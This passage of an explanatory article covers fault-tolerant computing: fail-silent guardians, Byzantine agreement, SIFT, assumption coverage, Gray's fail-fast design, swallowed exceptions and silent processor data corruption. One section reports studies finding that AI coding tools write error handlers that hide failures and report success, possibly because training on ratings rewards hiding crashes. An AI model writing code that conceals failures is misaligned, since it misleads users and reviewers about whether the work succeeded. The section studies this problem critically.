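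The guardian's central position also helps with a subtler fault. Suppose the specification requires every wheel computer to accept a message that arrives up to 5 microseconds late. Real receivers accept slightly more, say 6 microseconds at the two right wheels and 8 at the two left ones. All four meet the specification. If the pedal computer's clock drifts and a brake command arrives 7 microseconds late, the left wheels brake, the right wheels don't, and the car turns. Kopetz calls this a *slightly-out-of-specification* failure, and fault-injection experiments have produced such failures. It is a Byzantine failure because the receivers treat the same message differently, and a slightly slow clock is enough to cause it. A central guardian checks the timing once for all receivers and blocks the late message, so the failure is silent.

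The guardian can fail as well, but Kopetz assumes that the switch can't generate messages of its own. At worst it loses some messages, and a second switch with its own guardian carries copies of them.

### How many copies

Designers accept the additional hardware because silence is the easiest failure to survive. A system needs *f* + 1 fail-silent nodes to survive *f* failures, the same number as with components that only crash, but it needs 2*f* + 1 nodes if it has to outvote wrong values.

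Voting with 2*f* + 1 nodes works only if all the voters receive the same values. If a faulty node can send different values to different nodes, and messages carry no signatures, the system needs 3*f* + 1 nodes for the healthy ones to agree on what it sent. Three nodes are therefore too few to handle one such failure. Suppose C measures the pedal and sends the reading to A and B, which then send each other what they received. A received 40 from C, but B reports that it received 0. B might be faulty and C healthy, so A must use 40, because all healthy nodes should use a healthy node's reading. By the same reasoning, B must use 0 if it received 0 and A reports 40. But if C is faulty and sent 40 to A and 0 to B, both follow this rule, and two healthy nodes end up with different readings.

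Adding a fourth node, D, solves the problem. C sends its reading to the other three, and each of them passes on what it received. If C is faulty, A, B and D all get the same three numbers and take the majority, or an agreed default value if there is none. If B is faulty, A still has 40 from C and 40 from D, which outvote whatever B reports. Signatures also solve the problem, because B can't forge a message from C. If A sees both a 40 and a 0 signed by C, it has proof that C is faulty. In Powell's 2004 slides on GUARDS, a European architecture for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, the counts are four units without authentication, three with it, and two if each unit checks itself and fails only by crashing.

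These figures are node counts, and a self-checking node contains two processors. To survive one failure, fail-silent nodes need four processors, voting needs three and unsigned agreement needs four. Orion's modules survive three failures with eight processors, where voting would need seven and unsigned agreement ten. Fail-silent nodes therefore never need fewer processors than plain voting, but they avoid the exchange of results and the vote.

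### Assuming nothing: SIFT

Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) took the opposite approach in *SIFT*, their paper on a computer for aircraft control. They made no assumptions about how a unit fails and distinguished only between failed and working units. Older research on fault tolerance had dealt with simple faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, but large integrated circuits could fail in much more complicated ways, and any analysis of those would have been incomplete.

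Several processors, typically three, carry out each task in SIFT. Each processor can write only to its own memory, so a faulty one can't damage another's data. It can still offer wrong data for others to read, so a processor reads all three copies and uses the value on which at least two agree. Processors vote only at the start of each round of a task, so they can run up to 50 microseconds apart. They also record any disagreement between the copies. A supervising program, which itself runs on several processors, uses these records to identify the faulty unit and gives its tasks to others. After that, the system can survive another failure.

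The hardest part was keeping the clocks together. In the traditional method, each of three clocks regularly reads the other two and sets itself to the middle of the three values. This can fail if a faulty clock shows different values to the other two, even though the middle value is either a good clock's reading or lies between two good ones. Suppose clock A is 10 microseconds ahead of clock B, and the faulty clock C appears to A to be 20 microseconds ahead of B and to B to be 10 microseconds behind. Relative to B, A reads 0, 10 and 20, while B reads −10, 0 and 10. Each clock's own value is in the middle, so neither changes, and they drift further apart at each round until the system fails.

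Wensley and colleagues allowed for a broken clock that shows exactly the wrong time to each reader, though this may seem far-fetched. They argued that a weak electrical pulse can look different to different detectors, and that they could exclude only behaviour they could prove to be sufficiently improbable.

### The price of a wrong assumption

By that standard, a designer who uses two fail-silent nodes instead of SIFT's three has to show that non-silent failures are rare enough. Powell quantified this in 1992 with *assumption coverage*, the probability that a component which fails does so in the way its designers assumed. A proof that two nodes survive any single silent failure applies only if the failure is silent, so it can't guarantee that they survive a failure with a probability higher than the coverage.

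A more general assumption always has at least as much coverage as a narrower one, and the assumption that anything can happen has a coverage of 1. Powell adds that higher coverage doesn't necessarily make the system more dependable, since tolerating more kinds of failure requires additional nodes, which can fail too.

Suppose each node fails during a mission with probability *p*, and a fraction *c* of failures are silent. Two nodes that rely on silence can fail as a system in two ways. Exactly one node may fail, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and its failure is not silent, with probability 1 − *c*. Or both may fail, with probability *p*². The total is

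2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *p*².

A system of three voting nodes fails when at least two of them fail, silently or not, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Setting this equal to the expression for two nodes and subtracting *p*² from both sides gives 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) = 2*p*²(1 − *p*), so 1 − *c* = *p*. Two nodes are less likely to fail as a system than three only if the share of failures that aren't silent is smaller than the probability that a node fails.

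With *p* = 0.001, the expected numbers of system losses per million missions are as follows. The middle column is for a system with a third node that also relies on silence.

| Share of failures that are silent | Two fail-silent nodes | Three fail-silent nodes | Three voting nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 21 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9999 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3 |

At a coverage of 0.99, two fail-silent nodes are seven times worse than three that vote, and adding a third fail-silent node is worse still. The third node helps only in the rare case where the other two both go silent, and it adds another chance of a wrong output that nobody checks. At 0.9999 the order reverses, and the third node cuts the risk to a quarter of that with two.

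The more reliable the nodes are, the higher their coverage must be. If *p* falls by a factor of ten, the risk that two nodes fail together falls by a factor of a hundred, but the risk of a single wrong output falls only by a factor of ten, so wrong outputs become the main risk. In Powell's example, units last five years on average and the mission lasts ten hours, which makes *p* about 0.00023. By the formulas above, two nodes then beat three voting ones only if fewer than about one failure in 4,400 is not silent. Powell compares the two nodes with the four needed to tolerate arbitrary failures, which by the same arithmetic raises the threshold to roughly one in 1,750.

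The calculation assumes that nodes fail independently, that the voter never fails and that any failure which isn't silent defeats the system of two. The first assumption is the most doubtful. Hodson and colleagues list shared software, identical hardware, shared physical space and shared power or clock signals as ways one event can disable several units. Any of these could make the true values in all three columns, for fail-silent and voting nodes alike, far higher than the table shows. The second assumption is easier to defend if every receiver does its own voting, as in SIFT, because no single voter can then bring down the system. The third is too pessimistic, because the wheels can discard some faulty messages from the pedal computer, such as one with a bad checksum or a braking force above the physical maximum, and these failures are then as harmless as silence.

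The table also gives a fail-silent node the same chance of failing as an ordinary one. If each fail-silent node is a self-checking pair of processors with *p* = 0.001, it has a probability of about 0.002 of going silent, and the chance of losing both nodes is 4 in a million even with perfect coverage. Three ordinary processors with a perfect voter are slightly less likely to fail. With more copies, the pairs do better. Four pairs all fail in about 16 of a trillion missions, while seven voting processors lose their majority in about 35. The four pairs keep this advantage only if fewer than about 2.4 in a billion failures escape the comparators.

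### What fault injection has found

Experiments can test whether real nodes reach such figures. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) tested a Delta-4 network of four nodes by damaging the signals in one node's network controller. They forced up to three pins at a time to 0 or 1, on 86 chips of the controller board. Most of these faults were intermittent, which they considered the most likely kind. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each. In a typical series, 93% of the faults caused an error. They then checked whether the other three nodes still received the same messages in the same order and agreed on which nodes were connected.

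Controllers with only limited self-checking passed this test in 85.02% of the cases in which a fault had caused an error. Corrected protocol software raised the share to 90.32%. Controllers with duplicated hardware reached 99.55%, with 18 failures in 4,019 cases. Most of that improvement came from the duplication, because the newer software made no significant difference when the team tried it on the older controllers.

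In the failed cases, the faulty controller disturbed healthy nodes and caused one or more to leave the network. With the first controllers and software, all three healthy nodes dropped out in 3.45% of cases. A designer who assumed that a faulty node would not make others fail would have had no reason to plan for this.

The 99.55% measures how often the other nodes could carry on, which is not quite the *c* of the formula, because it includes some faults that the controller never detected but that did no visible harm. If we use it as *c* anyway, two nodes with *p* = 0.001 would fail about 10 times in a million missions, about three times as often as three voting nodes. Even so, using a model that included repairs, Arlat and colleagues estimated that the better Delta-4 network could on average run 500 to 2,000 times as long as a single node before its first failure.

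Kopetz reports measurements from later European projects, which injected millions of faults over more than ten years, using software, radiation, simulated chips and pins. They concern timing only, so they leave out nodes that send a wrong value on schedule:

- Without any guardian, there were about 50 silent failures for each one that was not silent.
- With a guardian beside each node, there were about 1,000.
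- With a central guardian, the experiments had produced no non-silent failure by 2004.

In the worked case, two nodes lose about 40 missions in a million at 50 to 1, and they lose as many as three voting nodes at almost exactly 1,000 to 1. Kopetz didn't rely on fail-silence for the values that nodes calculate. In his architecture, safety-critical tasks run on three nodes and a voter compares their results, so the guardians only have to block messages sent at the wrong time.

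If no failure escapes in *n* experiments, engineers can conclude only that the true share that escapes is below about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures escape, they would need about 30,000 experiments with no escapes, which would take 104 days at Delta-4's five minutes each. They would also have to inject the same mixture of faults that occurs in service, which nobody knows exactly.

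Engineers also rely on much stronger claims. Hodson and colleagues want reliability calculations to include failures that a design doesn't tolerate, with rare exceptions. Their example of an exception is true self-checking pair hardware, for which engineers accept a rate of undetectably wrong output of around 10⁻¹² per hour, too low to affect the result. If such a pair failed once in 10,000 hours, only one failure in 100 million could escape the comparator. Showing this by experiment would take about 300 million faults, or more than 2,800 years of five-minute tests on one machine. Engineers therefore have to get the figure by analysing the hardware, and the weakest point of that analysis is the claim that the two processors and the comparator share nothing that could break all of them at once.

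## Fail-fast: checking early and stopping at the first error found

A self-checking pair can't detect a mistake in the program that both of its processors run. To catch such a mistake, the program itself has to check whether its data make sense. These checks are central to the fail-fast idea that Jim Gray described while at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), he wrote that each module of a program should either work correctly or detect the fault, signal failure and stop.

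### Checks and detection latency

Gray wanted programs to check their inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures as a matter of course. Suppose a bank's program moves €200 from Anna's account to Ben's. It could check the following:

- *Input:* the amount is positive and both accounts exist.
- *Intermediate result:* Anna's new balance is her old balance minus €200.
- *Data structure:* all balances in the bank add up to the same total as before.
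- *Output:* the confirmation shows the same amount as the request.

*Detection latency* is the time between an error arising and a check finding it. A fail-fast program keeps it short, because a long latency allows more damage and makes the fault harder to find. Suppose the program takes €200 from Anna but adds €2,000 to Ben's account. If it checks the total after every transfer, it stops with one wrong balance that nobody has read yet. If it checks the total only at night, Ben may have spent the money by then, and staff have to find one faulty transfer among thousands.

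A fail-fast program stops only for errors that its checks detect. If the money goes to a different customer called Ben, all four checks pass. A self-checking pair compares every result, so it would catch a hardware fault that turned one plausible amount into another, which these checks might miss. But the pair would let through the refrigerator monitor's 7.5, while a program that counted the readings would stop. The two methods catch different faults, and a system can use both.

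Stopping a faulty module does little good if it has already damaged other modules. Gray therefore ran each module as a *process*, a running program with its own memory. Processes share no data and communicate only through messages. A faulty process can still send a wrong message, but it can't overwrite another process's memory, and the receiver checks the message like any other input. Some programming language designers argued that a compiler could isolate modules well enough by checking the code before it runs. Gray preferred checks at run time because the system can simply stop a process that misbehaves.

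Some processes will be too broken to signal anything. Gray suggested that each hardware module either signal its failure or regularly send a message that it is alive, so that others notice when the messages stop. In the worst case, a fail-fast module's failure is no easier to detect than a fail-silent module's.

### What makes stopping affordable

Extra checks make a program stop more often. How much this reduces availability depends on how long each stop lasts, since availability is the average time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. In Gray's account of a typical large system, a restart took about 90 minutes because the operating system, the database and a large network of terminals all had to start again. A program that stopped for 90 minutes after every 24 hours of running would be available 24/25.5 = 94% of the time. If a spare took over within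 five seconds of each stop, availability would be above 99.99%.

Gray's hardware example is a pair of discs holding the same data. He assumed that a disc lasts more than 10,000 hours on average and takes 24 hours to replace. The data become unavailable only if the remaining disc fails during the repair. If each disc lasts 10,000 hours on average, one of the two fails every 5,000 hours on average. The chance that the other fails within 24 hours is 24/10,000, or 0.0024. Both are therefore down once in 5,000/0.0024 ≈ 2.1 million hours, or about 240 years. Gray's paper gives "over 1000 years", which would be right if the discs lasted about 20,500 hours each or if repairs took less than six hours.

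His field data fall between the two figures. Tandem's customers ran more than 20,000 discs for over 100 million disc-hours. Both discs of a pair failed in 19 cases, or in 7 excluding new products with recurring problems. Gray concluded that a pair lasts more than 5 million hours in either case, but he seems to have divided disc-hours, rather than pair-hours, by the number of failures. If all the discs were in pairs, there were only 50 million pair-hours, so a pair lasted an average of 2.6 million hours with 19 failures and 7.1 million with 7, or about 300 and 800 years.

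Even 240 years is about 200 times as long as a single disc lasts. The gain depends on the discs being fail-fast, because a majority vote between two copies can't show which one is wrong. Gray contrasted such pairs with John von Neumann's early analysis of reliable machines built from unreliable parts, in which a machine needed 20,000-fold redundancy to run for 100 years between failures. Von Neumann's parts were less reliable, but Gray attributed the difference mainly to the lack of modules in von Neumann's model, where a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine.

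### What still made the systems fail

Gray then examined the failures that Tandem's customers reported over seven months. The customers ran more than 2,000 systems for a combined total of over 1,300 years and reported 166 failures, or one per 7.8 years of operation. Customer interviews suggested that about half of all failures went unreported, which reduces the interval to 3.8 years. Well-managed conventional systems failed about every two weeks, roughly 100 times as often.

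About a third of the failures came from new products that still had recurring problems. Gray set these aside, along with failures of discs that had no duplicate, which left 107. He attributed 42% of them to administration (maintenance, operators' actions and configuration), 25% to software, 18% to hardware and 14% to the environment, such as power cuts. The cause of 3% was unknown, and the rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

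Hardware was a small part of the problem because the spares worked. Gray estimated that these systems had had about 50,000 hardware faults, and that fewer than one in 1,000 had interrupted service. Duplicate modules protect less against human mistakes. In some cases, a technician working on one module unplugged the other one by mistake, putting both out of service.

These figures are limited evidence for fail-fast design. They come from the manufacturer, and they exclude new products, which makes the systems look better than they were for customers who bought those products. They also count only interruptions, so a transfer to the wrong account would not have appeared among the 166 failures unless it had also stopped the system. The data show that stopping rarely caused an outage, but not how often the checks missed an error.

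### Process pairs and retries

Gray applied the same method to software with *process pairs*, in which a primary process does the work on one processor and a backup on another takes over if the primary stops. He dismissed the most obvious version, in which both processes execute the same instructions at the same time. That version, like a self-checking pair, protects against broken hardware but not programming mistakes.

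In another version, the primary sends the backup a *checkpoint*, a record of what has changed, before each major step. The backup can then continue where the primary stopped. Checkpoints worked well at Tandem, but programmers found them hard to write. They can also carry an error to the backup if the primary's data are already wrong, which is another reason to keep detection latency short. Tandem reduced this risk by sending a description of each change, such as "subtract €200 from Anna's account", instead of a copy of the primary's memory. This also halved the number of messages.

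Restarting the same program after a programming mistake works if the mistake causes trouble only under rare conditions, and Gray conjectured that most mistakes in mature software are like this. Suppose the bank's program fails whenever two transfers from the same account arrive in the same millisecond. On the second attempt the timing is slightly different, and both go through. Gray called such a bug a *Heisenbug*, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, because it tends to disappear when a programmer looks for it. A *Bohrbug*, named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes a failure every time. If the program can't handle an apostrophe in a customer's name, every transfer to Mr O'Brien will fail, however often the program retries it. Bohrbugs are easy to find, so reviews, tests and months of use should remove most of them before the software matures.

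Gray supported this with one small experiment. He examined error logs from several dozen systems for faults in the spooler, the program that queues documents for printing. Its processes were fail-fast, and when one stopped, another retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the second process. This is a very good result for retrying, but it comes from a single well-tested program, and the logs contain only faults that a check caught. Gray also cited a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines existed for about 90% of software faults and kept the system running in 76% of those cases. He concluded that the routines made failures four times rarer. Counting faults without a routine, the system kept running in about 68% of cases, which makes failures about three times rarer.

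A later study, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), seems to contradict the conjecture. It examined 198 failures in five widely used systems that store or process data on many machines, and found that 74% were deterministic, meaning that the right sequence of inputs always reproduced them. But the sample consists of severe failures that users reported, so it would not include faults that a retry had already fixed. Also, 77% of the failures required two or more events, usually in a particular order, and those events may not recur after a restart.

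Still, one of their examples shows that a retry can fail indefinitely if it keeps starting from the same wrong data. The file system HDFS keeps several copies of each block of data and puts a block on a waiting list if it has too few. A user added data to a block that was on the list as version 100. The block became version 101, but the list still had the old number. When another machine became available, the system asked the machine holding the block to copy version 100 to it. That machine had only version 101, so it refused. The system kept sending the same request and getting the same refusal, so the block was left with too few copies.

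### Undoing unfinished work

A backup needs correct data to start from, and Gray's solution was the *transaction*, a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. With transactions, a backup needs no checkpoints of the work in progress and almost no information about what the primary was doing, which makes the backup much easier to program.

Suppose the primary takes €200 from Anna's account, then a check fails and it stops before adding the money to Ben's. The system undoes the unfinished transaction, so Anna gets her €200 back. The backup then runs the transfer again from the original request. If the primary had completed the transfer but stopped before confirming it, the terminal would repeat the request with the same sequence number. The backup would recognise the duplicate and send the confirmation without moving the money again.

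Transactions allow a program to stop at almost any point without leaving half-finished work, so a programmer can add checks freely. In Schneider's design, a program had to save enough in stable storage for another processor to continue. In Gray's, the database handles most of this, and the application programmer writes ordinary code and marks the beginning and end of each transaction. The database can restore a balance, but it can't undo every action. For example, it can't take back banknotes that a cash machine has paid out.

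### Fail-fast code

Programmers now use "fail-fast" mostly for a style of writing code, often without any backup process. Shore (2004), in *Fail Fast*, based it on *assertions*, small pieces of code that check a condition and stop normal execution if it is false. His main example is a function that looks up how many connections a web system may open at once. Here are two versions of it in the programming language Python:

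```python
# Substitutes a default
def max_connections(settings):
    return settings.get("max_connections", 10)

# Stops
def max_connections(settings):
    if "max_connections" not in settings:
        raise KeyError("max_connections not found in settings.txt")
    return settings["max_connections"]
```

If the setting is missing, the first function returns 10. The second raises an *exception*, a signal that interrupts the program until another part, an *exception handler*, deals with the problem. If there is no handler, the program ends and shows the message.

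Suppose a setting is meant to allow 500 connections, but a developer misspells its name in the file. If the code falls back on a default, the system starts and passes a quick test with one user. After the release, customers notice that it is sometimes very slow, and Shore estimates that finding the cause could take days. If the code throws an exception instead, the program stops on the developer's computer with a message giving the missing setting and the file, and the fix takes 30 seconds. A default does more harm when the setting protects something. If the refrigerator monitor can't find its alarm limit and falls back on 25 °C, the vaccines can spoil without an alarm.

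Defaults are still useful, since few people want to fill in 50 settings before they can start a program. But the function can't distinguish a setting somebody left out on purpose from one they misspelled. A program can resolve this by also rejecting names it doesn't recognise, so that it accepts a file without "max_connections" but stops at "max_conections".

Shore recommends assertions mainly where one part of a program passes data to another, because ordinary tests are better at finding mistakes within a single function. In one of his examples, a program reads the setting for a title's decoration when it starts. The setting is missing, so the program stores an empty value and crashes only later, when another function tries to use it. The error message points to that function, even though the function is correct. An assertion where the program stored the value would have pointed to the missing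 setting. In Venners (2003), *Programming Defensively*, Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas also discuss the importance of crashing near the cause.

Some developers switch assertions off before they deliver a program, so that customers never see a crash. Shore advises against this, because an error that appears only at a customer's site is the hardest to reproduce and the assertion's message may save days of work. But he also writes that "a crash is never appropriate", so he recommends one general error handler at the top of the program. In a system that works through a list of jobs, the handler records the error, alerts an administrator and continues with the next job. The failed job stops immediately and visibly, while the program keeps running. This is close to Gray's arrangement, with a job in place of a transaction.

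The programming language Erlang, which Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, applies the same principle throughout. An exchange can give every call its own small process. If a process encounters something unexpected, programmers usually "let it crash" instead of trying to repair the situation. A separate process, the *supervisor*, receives a signal and starts a replacement. If replacements keep crashing, for example more than three times in ten seconds, the supervisor stops as well and leaves the problem to the supervisor above it. A Heisenbug then drops one call, while repeated failures from a Bohrbug move up the hierarchy until someone has to investigate.

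Researchers at Stanford proposed *crash-only software* in 2003. The only way to stop a crash-only program is to crash it, and it runs its recovery procedure every time it starts. In most programs, recovery code runs only after a failure, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed for years. A crash-only program has to keep all important data in a separate store that survives the crash, much like the stable storage of a fail-stop processor.

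### Errors that nobody handles

An error signal helps only if the code that receives it reacts properly. Of the 198 failures Yuan and colleagues studied, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In 92% of these catastrophic failures, the software had detected and signaled a non-fatal error, but the code meant to handle it did so incorrectly.

Many of these mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the handler fell into one of three patterns. It was empty or only wrote a line to a log, it shut down the whole cluster of machines in response to a very broad class of errors, or it contained a comment such as "TODO" showing that the programmer never finished it. In another 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have revealed the fault. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that searches code for the three patterns, and it found 121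 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems. The developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

An exception caught by a handler that does nothing is often called a *swallowed exception*, because the error signal ends there and the program continues. Suppose the bank's program calls a function to save Ben's new balance, and the disc is full. The function raises an exception, but the handler is empty, so the program confirms the transfer. Although the function was fail-fast, the customer still gets an unsignaled content failure. The handlers that shut down the cluster make the opposite mistake by stopping far more than the part that failed. One unreadable file may justify stopping the task that needs it, but not hundreds of machines.

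The sample is small and probably not typical of all software. HBase, a database, accounts for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. All cases come from the developers' own lists of confirmed problems, which are less likely to include a program that returns slightly wrong results without an error message than one that crashes. The true share of failures that begin with a swallowed exception could therefore differ, but the study shows that such failures happen in mature, heavily tested systems.

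### Swallowed errors in AI-written code

AI coding tools now write a good deal of error handling, and several studies from 2026 examine how they do it. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes a typical fault, in which a function that saves data reports "ok" even when saving fails. The error handler writes a line to the log, but the calling program can't detect the failure, however carefully its author wrote it.

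Parris built a scanner for patterns of this kind and ran it on 955 files from AI-written changes and 955 files by human programmers, matched by programming language and file size. It flagged faulty exception handling 263 times in the AI files and 185 times in the human ones, about 40% more often. Across all the patterns it rates as severe, it flagged 415 cases in the AI files and 231 in the human ones. Scattered fallbacks, in which code quietly switches to a substitute when something fails, were about equally common, with 33 cases in the AI files and 35 in the human ones. The evidence supports the complaint that AI tools swallow exceptions more often than people do, but not that they invent more fallbacks.

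The result needs some caution. Parris works alone and publishes the scanner, and he concedes that not every pattern it flags is a defect. He also did not match the files by purpose. If AI tools wrote more scripts that download web pages, for example, their code would contain more exception handlers of every kind, including bad ones. An earlier comparison of 300 AI-written and 300 human-written files also found more faulty exception handling in the AI files, with 61 cases against 43, but the human files came from only 21 projects.

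Parris suspects that training is the cause. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and a rater is likely to mark down a program that crashes more than one that runs to the end with a wrong result. This could teach a model to hide failures. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody in these studies compared the same model before and after such training, which is the test Parris proposes. A simpler explanation for some of the pattern is that models learn from human code, which also contains many swallowed exceptions.

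Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined a much larger collection of 302,600 changes that AI tools had made to public projects. Overly broad exception handling was the most common problem their checking tools found, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of the problems in Python code. For example, Claude Code added a handler to the web-archiving program ArchiveBox that ignored any error while loading a file. The project fixed it within hours, but 22.7% of the problems of all kinds that they tracked were still in the latest version of the code.

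Liu and colleagues analysed only AI-written changes, so these numbers don't show that AI tools are worse than people. The numbers also overstate how many exceptions are swallowed, because a broad handler may report the error properly. The single handler that Shore recommends for the top of a program has to be broad.

Tests could catch many bad handlers, as Yuan and colleagues found for human code. But according to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covers 4,882 changes by five coding agents, error handling is the part of AI-written changes that tests most consistently miss. The share of error-handling code that no test ran reached 86% in Java and 81% in Python. Logs can't be relied on to reveal what the tests miss. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026), Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues found that agents changed logging code less often than people did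 in 58.4% of the 81 projects studied, and failed to follow 67% of requests to improve it.

Asking a second AI model to review the code may not help either. Parris had a language model review three files in which his scanner had flagged 22 points. The model approved all 15 flagged points in two of the files and missed two of the seven in the third. Three files are too few for a general conclusion, and the scanner could be wrong about some of the points.

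Some evidence also favours AI-written code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers undid changes by Claude Code 32% less often than changes by people in the same projects. For all three agents it studied, people's bug fixes also followed AI-written changes less often than the number of those changes would predict. It concludes that AI tools don't systematically introduce more defects, which may well be right for defects in general. But both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a swallowed exception makes that less likely. AI-written code could therefore have fewer known defects but more hidden ones, and these studies don't settle whether it does.

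### The three notions compared

Fail-stop and fail-silence are guarantees about what others see when a component fails. Fail-fast concerns checks inside the module that find errors early, and it guarantees less about what the module outputs. These checks should find an error sooner than Schneider's comparison of write requests does, but they may miss it entirely.

| | What others may receive | Who learns of the failure | How soon |
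|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop, as Schneider defines it | No wrong result; saved data stay readable | Every other processor can detect the halt | The halt comes before a wrong result is visible, possibly long after the error arose |
| Fail-silent | Correct output or none | Nobody directly; others notice that a message is missing | The node goes silent before a wrong output leaves it; others notice when the next message is overdue |
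| Fail-fast | Correct output, except for errors that no check catches | Whoever receives the signal; if the module can't send one, others notice its silence | As soon as a check finds the error, often before there is any output |

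## How often real machines and programs go wrong without halting

Real components are fail-stop, fail-silent or fail-fast only some of the time. Researchers have measured how often by deliberately putting faults into programs and by searching large fleets of machines for wrong results that nobody had reported.

### Programs that stop too late

In 1998, two researchers at the University of Michigan tested how often a faulty program halts before it saves wrong data. They chose Postgres, a database with many built-in checks, and set it to halt at any warning. They ran it on a simulated computer, which let them repeat runs exactly, and compared the memory and disc contents of faulty and fault-free runs. While Postgres processed bank transactions, they introduced 13 types of fault, such as a deleted instruction, a loop that ran once too often or a flipped bit in memory. For each type, they collected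 50 runs in which the fault took effect, 650 in total.

In 55% of the 650 runs, Postgres or the operating system detected an error and halted the program. In 44% the program ran to the end, and in 1% it got stuck in an endless loop. In 46 runs, or 7%, Postgres halted only after wrong data had reached the disc. About 358 runs ended in a halt, so roughly one halt in eight came too late, which is a more relevant figure than the 7% for anyone who relies on halts.

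Transactions cut the number of late halts from 46 to 15, or about one in 24, by undoing unfinished work, but they can't help once the transaction that saved the wrong data is complete. The median run continued for 4.3 million instructions after the fault took effect, compared with 13.8 million for runs that saved wrong data and 24.5 million for the 15 that transactions couldn't repair. These delays support Gray's insistence on short detection latency.

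In 2002, the same researchers studied how the method of saving data affects the result. They let three programs recover in three ways: with the program's own method, with a general-purpose library that saved the program's complete state at every step the user could see, and with the same library saving only when the program itself would have saved. For each program they collected 400 runs that either crashed or finished with a wrong result:

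| Program | Wrong result, no error detected | Wrong data saved by the program's own method | Wrong data saved, complete state, same moments | Wrong data saved, complete state, every visible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor (nvi) | 9% | 19% | 27% | 41% |
| Database (Postgres) | 6% | 1% | 11% | 34% |
| Spreadsheet (oleo) | 22% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

Frequent saving reduces the work lost in a crash, but it also makes a save between the error and the halt more likely, and the program then restarts from wrong data. The first column of figures is more serious, because no recovery method can help if no check notices the error. When the researchers put the faults into the operating system instead, the programs' own methods saved wrong data in only 1 to 4% of faulty runs, since the operating system usually crashed before the damage reached the program.

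The researchers chose the faults, so a different mix would give different shares. The results also depended on the program, and the spreadsheet missed more than three times as many errors as the database.

### Processors that calculate wrongly

All of these checks assume that the processor executes them correctly. A processor chip contains several *cores*, each of which can run a program on its own. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported that a few cores in Google's data centres sometimes calculated wrongly with no sign of trouble. Google discovered the problem when a data-analysis system began to give wrong answers after a change to a low-level library. The change was correct, but it made servers use some rare instructions more often, and a small group of servers repeatedly executed those instructions incorrectly. Google found a few such cores per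 several thousand machines and withheld the exact rate for business reasons.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes tests at Facebook, now Meta, on hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months. Engineers found hundreds of faulty processors, a rate on the order of one in a thousand. One case was discovered because files were missing from a database. Before unpacking a compressed file, a program calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was 0. On core 59 of one processor, the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ came out as 0 instead of 156, although the same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². The program therefore treated some files as empty and never wrote them. The machine's logs showed no errors, so engineers had to turn on detailed logging at every step on all the machines to find the faulty one. They then had to cut a 430,000-line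 listing of machine code to 60 lines that reproduced the fault.

A defective core can produce a wrong result for one calculation and a correct result for the next because it has separate circuits for different kinds of calculation. A defect in the multiplier doesn't affect a program that only adds. Even a damaged circuit may give wrong results only for numbers that send a signal through the defect, and only at certain voltages, temperatures or clock speeds. Most programs on such a core run normally, and the same program may fail on one run and succeed on the next.

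Checksums miss these errors because they detect only changes made to data after the checksum is computed. Suppose the bank's program adds €200 to Ben's €1,000 on a defective core and gets €1,100 instead of €1,200. It computes a checksum from 1,100 and saves both. Every later check passes because the saved 1,100 still matches its checksum.

Even a check that repeats the work can fail if it runs on the same core. Hochschild and colleagues found a core that made matching mistakes when it encrypted and decrypted data. Decrypting the data on that core returned the original text, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish. The data-security company Rubrik (2026) had a similar problem with a faulty multiplication instruction. From about April 2024, a small percentage of its encrypted data would no longer decrypt. An authentication code made the software report an error instead of returning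 wrong data, but only when somebody tried to read saved data. Rubrik reports that it recovered everything.

Later figures from Google are more precise. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The industry target is at most 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million can corrupt data silently. Across 11 types of machine, the number ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer generations. Mitra and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound because their tests don't find every defect.

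The median defective processor gave an incorrect output about once in 1,220 hours of testing, or every 51 days. In a fleet of 100,000 processors, about 100 would be defective, and at the median rate they would together produce two wrong results a day.

For one widely used type of server, Mitra and colleagues list how Google found the machines with defective chips, including those that only crash:

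- Tests before the machine went into service found 12%.
- Later tests, during idle time or repairs, found 29%.
- Crashes and other suspicious events found 49%.
- Checks that programmers had built into important services found 10%.

Crashes can help identify chips that corrupt data, because many of these chips also crash programs. Google suspects a core if it accounts for at least 80% of the operating system's crashes on its machine, with at least five crashes at three or more different points in the code within 30 days. A software bug would tend to crash the system at the same point, whichever core was running it. More than 70% of the cores that met this rule silently corrupted data, and fewer than 10% were false alarms. This rule would miss a core that corrupts data but never causes a crash.

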